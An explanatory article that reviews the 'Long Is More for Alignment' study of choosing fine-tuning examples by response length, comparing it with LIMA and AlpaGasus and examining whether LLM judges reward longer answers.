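# "Long Is More for Alignment": choosing fine-tuning data by response length, compared with LIMA-style curation

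## The length rule and the curated datasets it was tested against

Instruction fine-tuning teaches a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, to answer requests. Developers collect pairs of instructions and responses worth imitating, then train the base model further on them. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and two colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL proposed keeping only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from an ordinary dataset, which takes very little work. They reported that a model trained this way usually beat one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had curated by hand, when other language models judged the answers.

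### Why a thousand examples might be enough

A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because exam papers and quiz pages list questions one after another. Fine-tuning uses the same training objective on pairs of instructions and responses. A program splits each pair into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to each token of the response, given everything before it, and each training step adjusts the model's weights to raise those probabilities.

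Many developers then add preference training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the whole process "alignment", by which they usually mean little more than making a model behave like a helpful assistant.

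In early 2023, models were commonly fine-tuned on tens of thousands to millions of prompt-response pairs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that most of this data was unnecessary. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning only teaches it which of the many formats in its training text to use with a user. The web contains expert answers as well as jokes, rants and product listings, and on this view fine-tuning teaches the model to respond in the style of the expert answers. They concluded that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

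Choosing examples well matters more in a small set, because each curt or muddled response makes up a larger share of 1,000 examples than of 52,000. The style of an example also matters more than the facts in it. Zhou and colleagues tested part of this on a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training on filtered answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, instead of unfiltered ones, raised the model's score by half a point on a six-point helpfulness scale. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to sixteenfold had no visible effect on the score.

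*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* provided more direct support by comparing base models with their tuned versions token by token. The two behaved nearly identically at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic tokens. This fits the hypothesis, but changing a few tokens early in an answer can change everything after them, so tuning may still have a large effect.

The hypothesis is also rather vague, because Zhou and colleagues claim that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model but do not say what counts as sufficient. *MetaAI*, a forum critique of LIMA, rejects this corollary because a small set of well-behaved examples is equally consistent with a writer who behaves well until some trigger arrives. A commenter replied that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. The idea has spread despite these objections, and the textbook *Deep Learning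 for Physicists* (2026) still presents "less is more" as the lesson of LIMA and credits small, diverse sets with better generalisation.

### Curating by hand and filtering by score

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied instructions and uniform responses, all in the voice of a helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from community websites, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. They lightly edited some of the 50 to match.

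| Source in LIMA | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the LIMA authors | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |

From Stack Exchange, the LIMA team took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The team chose Reddit examples by hand, because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. In the responses they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that this consistent format helped.

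So LIMA already contained a length rule, at least for its Stack Exchange portion. Responses across the whole set are also long, averaging about 685 tokens based on the table's figures. The 200 wikiHow articles account for more than half of all the response text.

Other groups avoided the human labour by having models write the data. Alpaca-52k is the best known of these pools, the larger datasets from which people select training examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written instruction-response pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar ones. They ended up with 52,000 pairs for under $500. The method simplified the one in *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which a language model generates tasks and answers, a filter removes bad ones, and the rest become training data. Alpaca-52k has well-known faults, including wrong answers,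 empty outputs and instructions that a text model cannot carry out, such as requests for images. Its responses are also short, as text-davinci-003's tended to be.

*WizardLM* (2023) built Evol-Instruct-70k from Alpaca-52k by having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions over four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT applied one of six operations, chosen at random, to each instruction. Five made the instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth replaced it with a new, rarer one from the same domain. ChatGPT also wrote the responses. A filter dropped failed rewrites, including those that drew a short reply containing "sorry". The four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, and Evol-Instruct-70k is a sample of 70,000 of them.

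In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca-52k by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate the accuracy of each example's response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples rated 4.5 or higher. The filter removed a larger share of the coding examples (88%) than of the dataset overall (82%), which Chen and colleagues blamed for the resulting model's weaker coding.

To match LIMA's size, Zhao and colleagues also needed a 1,000-example version of AlpaGasus. The scores move in half-point steps, so thousands of examples share the top scores and can't be ranked any further. According to the notes on their released data, Zhao and colleagues sampled uniformly among examples that scored 4.5. The smaller set is therefore close to a random draw from the examples that passed the filter. It may also understate how well the method works, since Chen and colleagues had found that random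 draws of 3,000 and 6,000 examples from their filtered set trained worse models than all 9,229 did.

### Selecting by length

The length rule ranks the examples in a pool by the number of tokens in their responses and keeps the top 1,000. The length of the instruction plays no part, and nobody checks whether the response is correct. Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 to match LIMA and to see how well such a small set could work. The rule keeps about 2% of the examples in Alpaca-52k and requires only token counts, whereas LIMA took roughly weeks of human attention and AlpaGasus took 52,000 calls to a commercial model.

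Two observations prompted the idea. LIMA's responses are much longer than Alpaca's, and research had shown that preference training tends to lengthen a model's answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this lengthening on three datasets. On one of them, a set of long-form questions, average answers grew from 100 tokens to 230 during RLHF. When they compared only answers of similar length from before and after, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. An automated judge preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did about a percentage point better than ordinary RLHF.

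Going from those findings to the length rule is a fairly bold guess. Singhal and colleagues studied a later stage of training, and they could not say how much their automated judge itself rewarded length. Their results could mean that long answers are more informative, or that reward models and judges share a crude preference for length. Zhao and colleagues treated length as a heuristic worth trying on the data for the earlier stage.

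The 1,000 examples that the length rule selects from Alpaca-52k barely overlap with the 1,000 that AlpaGasus selects. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the longest examples a score of 3.5, so a threshold of 4.5 would have excluded them. If the scorer's ratings measure quality, the length rule selects mostly mediocre examples.

Selecting the 1,000 longest responses can produce a moderately long or a very long set, depending on the pool. LIMA's responses are on average more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca, which would put the Alpaca average somewhere under 350 tokens. If longer training data were always better, LIMA would therefore be the better training set of the two. The 1,000 longest responses in Evol-Instruct-70k, however, average more than twice the length of LIMA's, because ChatGPT, which wrote them, produced longer responses than text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's.

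### Rewriting the responses

Long responses are not necessarily well organised, so Zhao and colleagues added an optional second step that they call introspection. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each instruction with its existing response and told it to act as a "helpful, precise but picky assistant". They told it first to explain why the answer was not good, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure, and then to use those reasons to write a better answer with the same content. They suggested adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. The refined set pairs the 1,000 original instructions with the new responses.

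The refinement prompt is written as if every response has something wrong with it. Refinement also changes more than style. In the Alpaca version, it replaces text written by text-davinci-003 with text from a newer and stronger model, so a better result from the refined set is not evidence for the effect of length alone.

Some of the training runs also used NEFTune (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. NEFTune adds random noise to these numbers, but only during training. For a sequence of L tokens with embeddings of d numbers each, it draws L × d values uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies them all by α/√(Ld), where α sets the noise level. The average square of each draw is 1/3, so the unscaled noise has a magnitude of about √(Ld/3), and the scaling brings it to about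 α/√3 regardless of text length. Zhao and colleagues set α to 5 for their smallest Llama model and to 3 for the other two models.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording, formatting and length of the fine-tuning data, so it relies more on what it learned in pretraining. They found that training on Alpaca with noise made the model fit Alpaca's responses less closely and Evol-Instruct's slightly more closely, which is consistent with reduced memorisation. Noise also made the models' answers longer, which complicates its use in a study of response length.

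### The training runs

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three base models: Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.1. "7B" and "13B" mean 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three models date from 2023 and were small even then. By late 2026, they and the OpenAI models that wrote and graded the data are obsolete.

For a given base model, Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every 1,000-example set, including 15 epochs (passes through the data) and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example. Comparisons among the longest-1,000 set, LIMA and the small AlpaGasus therefore vary only the data, unless NEFTune is involved. Comparisons with a full pool also vary several training settings. On Llama-2-7B, they trained on all of Alpaca-52k for 3 epochs with a limit of 512 tokens, twice the peak learning rate and a different schedule; on Llama-2-13B, they trained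 on it for 5 epochs. With 128 examples per update, the full Alpaca run on the 7B model comes to about 1,200 updates and the 1,000-example runs to fewer than 120.

The short window matters most for Evol-Instruct-70k. Its longest responses average well over 1,000 tokens, so training on the full pool at 512 tokens would have included only the beginning of the examples that the length rule selects. If the model trained on the small set performs better, part of the reason may be that its training included those responses in full.

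The comparisons with the length rule also used LIMA outside its original setting. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama and chose which version to keep by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts. They noted that 7-billion-parameter models trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples. In the comparisons, "LIMA" means only the dataset, applied to base models at most a fifth the size of the original, though the longest-1,000 set was tested under the same conditions.

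## What judges preferred, and whether they were rewarding length

Most of the evidence for the length rule comes from LLM judges, language models that compare two answers or score a single one. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,030 prompts from five existing test sets: 300 from LIMA's, 252 from Self-Instruct's, 218 from WizardLM's, 180 from Koala (real questions people had posted online) and 80 from Vicuna. Two models fine-tuned on different data answered each prompt, and a judge rated both answers from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. They used two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and allowed ties.

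On Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples to the one trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons. It preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%, and the rest were ties. PaLM 2 gave a similar split, 47.0% to 26.1%. With GPT-4 as judge, the longest-example model led on all five test sets, including LIMA's own (46% to 26%). It won by much more against models trained on the 1,000-example AlpaGasus (67.7% to 15.8%) and all of Alpaca-52k (72.4% to 15.2%). AlpaGasus should do best at its original size of about 9,000 examples, but a model trained on the 9,000 longest examples in Alpaca-52k still beat it on all five test sets.

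Some of the answers that Zhao and colleagues printed hint at what the judges may have liked. One prompt asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary starting in Basel. The longest-1,000 model planned all five days in readable prose, but recommended a local cheese that does not exist. The LIMA model repeatedly listed the same restaurants and bars, and broke off before the fifth day. A judge could reasonably prefer the complete itinerary without caring about length, though it might well fail to notice that the cheese was invented.

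The advantage over LIMA was smaller on Mistral-7B, where GPT-4 preferred the longest-1,000 model 44.2% to 33.9%. On Llama-2-13B, LIMA won 44.3% to 36.2%. PaLM 2 preferred the same model as GPT-4 in both cases. With Evol-Instruct-70k as the pool, the length rule beat LIMA more clearly on Llama-2-7B (54.3% to 21.6%), but it beat AlpaGasus-style selection from the same pool by only 38.3% to 35.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Evol-Instruct has better examples to begin with, so selecting by GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores also finds fairly good ones.

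### Scores on shared benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Small models from 2023 rarely beat GPT-4 Turbo, so their win rates are low. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' scores, in percent.

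| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca-52k | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 examples | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| Longest-1,000 set (Alpaca) | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| Refined set (Alpaca) | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |
| Refined set with NEFTune | 7.88 | 11.94 | 8.76 |

On Llama-2-7B, the longest-1,000 set's win rate is 0.42 points higher than LIMA's, the equivalent of about three more wins on 805 prompts. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 3% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap this small could easily be chance. The longest-1,000 set also leads by about three wins on Mistral-7B, and LIMA leads by about seven on Llama-2-13B.

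The length rule also loses to quality scoring in two places. With Evol-Instruct as the pool, AlpaGasus-style selection scored 4.32 on Llama-2-7B and the length rule 4.09. On Llama-2-13B, AlpaGasus scored 4.87 and the longest-1,000 model 4.80, although GPT-4 preferred the longest-1,000 model 65.9% to 17.4% when it compared the two directly. These two results probably differ because the opponents differ. Against GPT-4 Turbo, a weak model gets most of its score from the few answers good enough to compete, so a model can write better answers than its rival on most prompts without producing more that can compete with GPT-4 Turbo's.

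On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4 scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The longest-1,000 set and LIMA were nearly level on Llama-2-7B (3.96 and 3.95). On Mistral-7B, the longest-1,000 set scored 5.80, behind both LIMA (6.18) and AlpaGasus (6.06). On Llama-2-13B, it beat LIMA 5.32 to 5.18, having lost to it on the other two measures, though the full Alpaca-52k set scored 5.40. None of the three measures shows the unrefined longest-1,000 set ahead of LIMA on all three base models.

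### What refinement added

The refined set did much better. GPT-4 preferred it to LIMA in about 60% of comparisons on each base model, and preferred LIMA in about 20%. On AlpacaEval with Llama-2-7B, refinement nearly doubled the win rate, from 3.16% to 6.00%, a gain of about 23 prompts. Llama-2-Chat-7B, which Meta had trained on 27,000 examples and about 3 million preference pairs, scored lower, at 4.96%. Adding NEFTune raised the refined set's score to 7.88%, the second highest on the leaderboard for any model built on Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, the refined set scored 6.00, below LIMA's 6.18, and matched LIMA only with NEFTune.

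On Llama-2-7B, refinement achieved this with slightly shorter answers, so longer output can't explain the gain there. On the other two base models, the AlpacaEval answers grew by about a quarter (Mistral-7B) and a half (Llama-2-13B). Much of the improvement may come from switching to GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the training answers. The earlier Reflection-Tuning project used a ChatGPT-type model to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples. A Llama-2-7B trained on the rewritten examples scored 5.93%, almost the same as the refined set's 6.00%. Selecting by length made the rewriting far cheaper, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain came from the rewriting. Zhao and colleagues did not report a refined version of 1,000 randomly chosen examples, which would have separated the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

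### The length-bias objection

Training on long responses makes a model write longer answers, so a judge that prefers longer answers whatever their quality would favour the length rule even if the rule did nothing else. The judge in AlpacaEval does respond to length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. GPT-4 Turbo itself won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Asking for detail raised the win rate of Alpaca-7B, the original model trained on Alpaca-52k, from 2.6% to 2.9%. That rise of 0.3 points is small, but the gap between the longest-1,000 set and LIMA is only 0.42 points.

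Newer judges vary in how much they favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the judges favoured the longer answer more often than the humans did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) included tests with answers that had been lengthened but not improved. Llama and two Gemini judges tended to prefer the padded versions, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the originals. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and links a doubling of length to a rank 1.31 places better.

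In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias. Across 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 on MT-Bench. They used a single set of judging instructions and did not hold quality fixed, so they could have missed a preference for length if the longer answers were also somewhat worse. The bias seems to vary with the judge, the task and the way researchers measure it. None of this can show how GPT-4 and PaLM 2 behaved in Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, so the controls in that study matter more.

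### Answer length in the comparison with LIMA

The objection that judges were rewarding length applies most to the wins over Alpaca-52k and AlpaGasus. On Llama-2-7B, the longest-1,000 model's answers averaged 225 tokens, against 86 for Alpaca-52k and 100 for AlpaGasus. The LIMA model's answers averaged 212 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues concluded from this small difference that length was not the main reason judges preferred the longest-1,000 model to LIMA. Their result on Mistral-7B is better evidence, because the longest-1,000 model beat LIMA with shorter answers, averaging 184 tokens against 208.

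However, the longest-1,000 model's margin over LIMA fell as its answers became shorter relative to LIMA's. Its answers were 6% longer on Llama-2-7B, where it led by 18 points; 12% shorter on Mistral-7B, where it led by 10; and about 15% shorter on Llama-2-13B, where it trailed by 8. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the base models differ in many other ways, but a moderate length bias would produce this pattern. Similar average lengths can also hide large differences on individual prompts, and the judge sees only one prompt at a time.

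AlpacaEval's length column seems to show a larger gap on Llama-2-7B, with 1,810 for the longest-1,000 model and 1,360 for LIMA. The figures fit a count of characters, at roughly four or five to a token, if answers were also somewhat longer on AlpacaEval than on the other test prompts, where the longest-1,000 model averaged 225 tokens. The figures can't be token counts, because answers were limited to 2,048 tokens and an average of 1,810 would mean that most ran close to the limit. The longest-1,000 model's answers were thus a third longer than LIMA's on AlpacaEval, and it led by three prompts. On Llama-2-13B the lengths were almost equal (1,104 and 1,097) and LIMA won. On Mistral-7B the longest-1,000 model's answers were shorter (937 against 1,197), and it won by about three prompts.

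### Matching the lengths

Zhao and colleagues also tried to equalise the lengths directly. On Llama-2-7B, they blocked the end-of-text token, which a model produces to finish its answer, until an answer reached 150 tokens. None of the prompts they tried worked on that model. On Mistral-7B, they prompted the opponents for a certain number of paragraphs to lengthen their answers. For the comparison with AlpaGasus, they also told the longest-1,000 model to use as few words as possible. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts before and after these changes, with the longest-1,000 model's figure first in each pair.

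| Base model and opponent | Original length, tokens | Wins and losses, % | Adjusted length, tokens | Wins and losses, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca-52k | 225 / 86 | 72.4 / 15.2 | 202 / 199 | 66.3 / 17.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpaGasus | 225 / 100 | 67.7 / 15.8 | 202 / 153 | 57.0 / 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-52k | 184 / 86 | 78.8 / 9.5 | 184 / 197 | 56.3 / 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpaGasus | 184 / 106 | 67.4 / 14.5 | 158 / 143 | 45.4 / 32.0 |

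The longest-1,000 model still won every time, including when PaLM 2 was the judge, so length bias alone probably does not explain its advantage over these two opponents. But the margins shrank, and on Mistral-7B they fell by about half against Alpaca-52k and by three quarters against AlpaGasus.

Blocking the end-of-text token may make the opponent's answers worse as well as longer, because a model that has finished its answer and cannot stop will probably ramble. It also left AlpaGasus's answers well short of the longest-1,000 model's, at 153 tokens against 202. Asking for more paragraphs is more natural, and the test against Alpaca-52k on Mistral-7B is the cleanest of the four, because the longest-1,000 model answered as usual and wrote slightly less than its opponent. Even there, a model that learned from short responses has to stretch its answers to reach the requested length.

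Two other checks are weaker. In one, Zhao and colleagues doubled the limit on AlpacaEval answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer from their best Llama-2-7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, while its win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%. A higher limit only affects answers that had already reached the old one. At four characters per token, the increase would be explained if about 8% of answers used the whole extra allowance. The model had probably failed to stop in those answers, so a sensible judge would not reward the extra text. The check doesn't test whether the judge prefers a good 300-token answer to a good 200-token one.

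They also tracked the refined model, trained with NEFTune, over its 15 epochs. After an early stage, its answers got steadily shorter while its win rate rose, so length alone did not earn a high score. But much of the shortening may come from the model learning to end its answers, which would improve its score whether or not the judge had a length bias.

### The human study

Human preferences offer a check that does not depend on a language model. Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from the five test sets and collected 425 human judgements comparing answers from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the longest-1,000 set with answers from the same model fine-tuned on Alpaca-52k. The longest-1,000 model won 71.0% of the time, close to its 72.4% win rate when GPT-4 judged the same pair. They told the human judges to choose the more relevant and helpful answer and to ignore length and tone.

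This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had a taste that people do not share. It does less to answer the objection that judges rewarded length, because people like long answers too. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's original developers did not control for length because they had found similar biases in humans. Asking people to ignore length may reduce this bias, but in this study one side's answers were typically more than twice as long.

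The human study and all four length-matched tests used Alpaca-52k or AlpaGasus as the opponent, never LIMA. Zhao and colleagues called their evidence against length bias "conclusive", which seems too strong. They have good evidence that the length rule improves on AlpaGasus and on Alpaca-52k, the pool it selects from. The claim that it beats hand curation like LIMA's still depends on LLM judges comparing answers of roughly similar average length.

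### Adjusting the score instead

Another approach leaves the answers alone and corrects the win rate afterwards. Dubois and colleagues posed a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's? For each model, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length on a given prompt, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The prompt's difficulty is γ, which is the same for all models, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The tanh function flattens for large differences, since the thousandth extra word should matter less than the hundredth. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero to remove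 the length term, then average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts to get the length-controlled win rate.

Dubois and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps φ small, to prevent developers from cheating by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When they tried this truncation on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

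The adjustment made scores harder to inflate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose English instructions are fairly simple, and that it doesn't correct a judge's other faults. According to the documentation for the benchmark's software, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, these may include favouring style over factual accuracy.

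It is also unclear whether the effect of length should be removed at all, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wants. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, while "information mass" is the amount of information in an answer, which does. On this account, length affects judges because longer answers usually contain more information, so a length-controlled score would discount some real helpfulness along with the padding.

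For weak models, the length correction can be much larger than the differences in Zhao and colleagues' results. It raised Alpaca-7B, whose answers average only 396 characters, from 2.6% to 5.9%, and lowered Guanaco-13B, whose answers average 1,774 characters, from 3.5% to 3.0%. Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores are all unadjusted. On Llama-2-7B, the longest-1,000 set scored 3.16% and Alpaca-52k scored 2.74%, but the longest-1,000 model's answers were three times as long. A correction of this size could easily reverse that lead.

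Length control produced a reversal of this kind in a later experiment. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 5,000 examples chosen from Evol-Instruct-70k in several ways. Training on the longest responses gave a raw win rate of 5.86%, compared with 4.91% for a filter that skips examples too similar to those already chosen. After length control, the longest responses scored 7.04% and the filter 9.55%. The 2.5-point gap amounts to about 20 prompts, so it is less likely to be noise than most of the gaps between unrefined sets in Zhao and colleagues' table. However, the experiment used five times as many examples as the original rule, and Yang and colleagues had no length-controlled score for LIMA.

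## Experiments that change the examples or the training run

LIMA and AlpaGasus differ from the longest-1,000 set in many ways besides response length, so a win over either does not show how much length contributed. A random draw from the same pool is a better comparison because it keeps the source and number of examples the same. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on the 1,000 longest, 1,000 random and 1,000 shortest examples from each of three pools: Alpaca-52k, Evol-Instruct-70k and OpenHermes-2.5, which combines about a million examples from different sources. PaLM 2 compared the models' answers in pairs, and GPT-4 scored each model on MT-Bench.

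| Pool | Longest against random, wins and losses, % | Longest against shortest, wins and losses, % | MT-Bench: longest / random / shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52k | 72.1 / 9.9 | 97.0 / 0.4 | 3.96 / 3.74 / 1.78 |
| Evol-Instruct-70k | 39.7 / 31.2 | 93.4 / 1.7 | 4.27 / 4.03 / 2.34 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 84.3 / 5.3 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 4.18 / 4.06 / 1.46 |

The wins over models trained on the shortest examples are less informative than they look. Alpaca's shortest responses are probably single words, numbers and some of the pool's empty outputs, and a model trained on those will learn to answer the same way.

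The comparison with random examples is more useful, though its result varies widely by pool. The longest examples led by 62 points on Alpaca-52k but by less than 9 on Evol-Instruct-70k. ChatGPT wrote fairly long responses for Evol-Instruct, so a random thousand of them probably includes plenty of detailed answers. On OpenHermes-2.5, PaLM 2 preferred the model trained on the longest examples by the widest margin of the three pools, but the MT-Bench gap was the narrowest, at 0.12 points. A length bias in the pairwise comparisons could explain this difference, but so could noise in MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

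The random 1,000 examples from Alpaca-52k also scored 3.74 on MT-Bench, the same as the full pool and slightly above the 1,000-example AlpaGasus (3.63). *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) likewise reports that most "self-scoring" selection methods did not significantly beat random selection on large pools. In that study, filtering by token length gave more stable results, especially with a relatively weak base model such as Llama-3-8B, though it was not the best choice for every model.

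Selecting purely by length may also draw too heavily on wordy sources. OpenHermes-2.5 records where each example came from, so Zhao and colleagues could select long responses while preserving the mix of sources. This raised the MT-Bench score from 4.18 to 4.31 on Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 on Mistral-7B. Training Mistral-7B on the full million examples scored 7.22. The gains from preserving the mix are small enough to be chance, although both base models improved.

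### More to learn from each example

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses help because they contain more information and are harder to fit. A model can memorise a short answer quickly, but to fit a long one it has to learn how such answers are written and how to stay on topic. As evidence, they tracked the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the responses it is training on, for subsets of the longest, shortest and randomly chosen examples. The subsets started at different losses, so the researchers divided each curve by its starting value. On both Alpaca-52k and Evol-Instruct-70k, the loss fell most slowly for the longest examples.

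This evidence is indirect, because a thousand responses of several hundred tokens each contain far more text to memorise than a thousand short ones, so one would expect slower progress whether or not the text was worth learning. Responses scrambled into nonsense would also be hard to fit, and nobody would expect them to train a good assistant. A better test would compare sets of equal length that differ in how hard they are to fit, and check whether the harder set trained the better model. Zhao and colleagues write that the reason for the method's success "remains elusive", and they accept that length alone is not sufficient, because LIMA's responses are longer still.

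Research on reasoning models has come closer to separating length from difficulty. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training examples that each combined two independent maths problems, which doubled the length of the reasoning, with examples containing one harder problem. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on either kind of example. The researchers credit the length of the reasoning, not the difficulty. But an example with two problems also contains two worked solutions, so the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of longer text from the benefit of more solutions.

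### Style, or the kind of task

In the same month as Zhao and colleagues, Shen (2024) independently reported in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that selecting the longest responses worked well, but explained it differently. Shen started from the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the model already knows that Paris is the capital of France, an example stating that fact teaches it nothing, and the useful examples are those that show how a helpful person answers. Such answers might include courteous phrases, signposts like "first of all" and numbered lists. These features are hard to search for directly, so Shen used length as a rough substitute, reasoning that a more detailed answer is usually more helpful if it meets the request.

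Shen fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on selections from Alpaca-52k, Evol-Instruct-70k and Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. GPT-4 judged the answers on the same five test sets that Zhao and colleagues used. The "winning score" is

1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

so 1 means an even contest, 2 means the longest examples won every time, and 0 means they lost every time. "Quality" in the table means selection by ChatGPT's ratings, as in AlpaGasus. For "diversity", Shen grouped the instructions into 100 clusters by similarity and drew equally from each.

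| Longest examples selected | Against full pool | Against random | Against quality | Against diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-52k, 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Alpaca-52k, 9,000 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Evol-Instruct-70k, 4,200 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 |

Models trained on the longest examples won every comparison in the table, including those on Dolly, where people wrote the responses. Their advantage over models trained on examples chosen in other ways was again smallest on Evol-Instruct-70k. Shen also trained models on the shortest examples from each pool, and these scored between 0.15 and 0.21 against models trained on the full pools.

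Shen used the same learning rate, batch size and three epochs for every set, which avoids one weakness of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons with full pools. The model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses therefore received only about 23 updates, compared with roughly 1,200 for the model trained on the full pool, and still won easily.

The result for Evol-Instruct is less certain. Shen first trained on the longest 1,000 examples, found that they gave worse results than the full pool, and then raised the number to 4,200. Zhao and colleagues had reported better results with 1,000 than with the full pool. The findings may differ because Zhao and colleagues limited the full pool's examples to 512 tokens (Shen allowed 2,048) or because they trained on the small set for 15 epochs (Shen used three).

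To check for length bias, Shen read 50 comparisons that the longest-1,000 model had won against the full Alpaca model. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 and Shen both preferred the winner for its detail. In 4 of the 50, GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen then removed "level of details" from the judging criteria and told GPT-4 not to let length influence it. The new verdicts matched the original ones 94.17% of the time.

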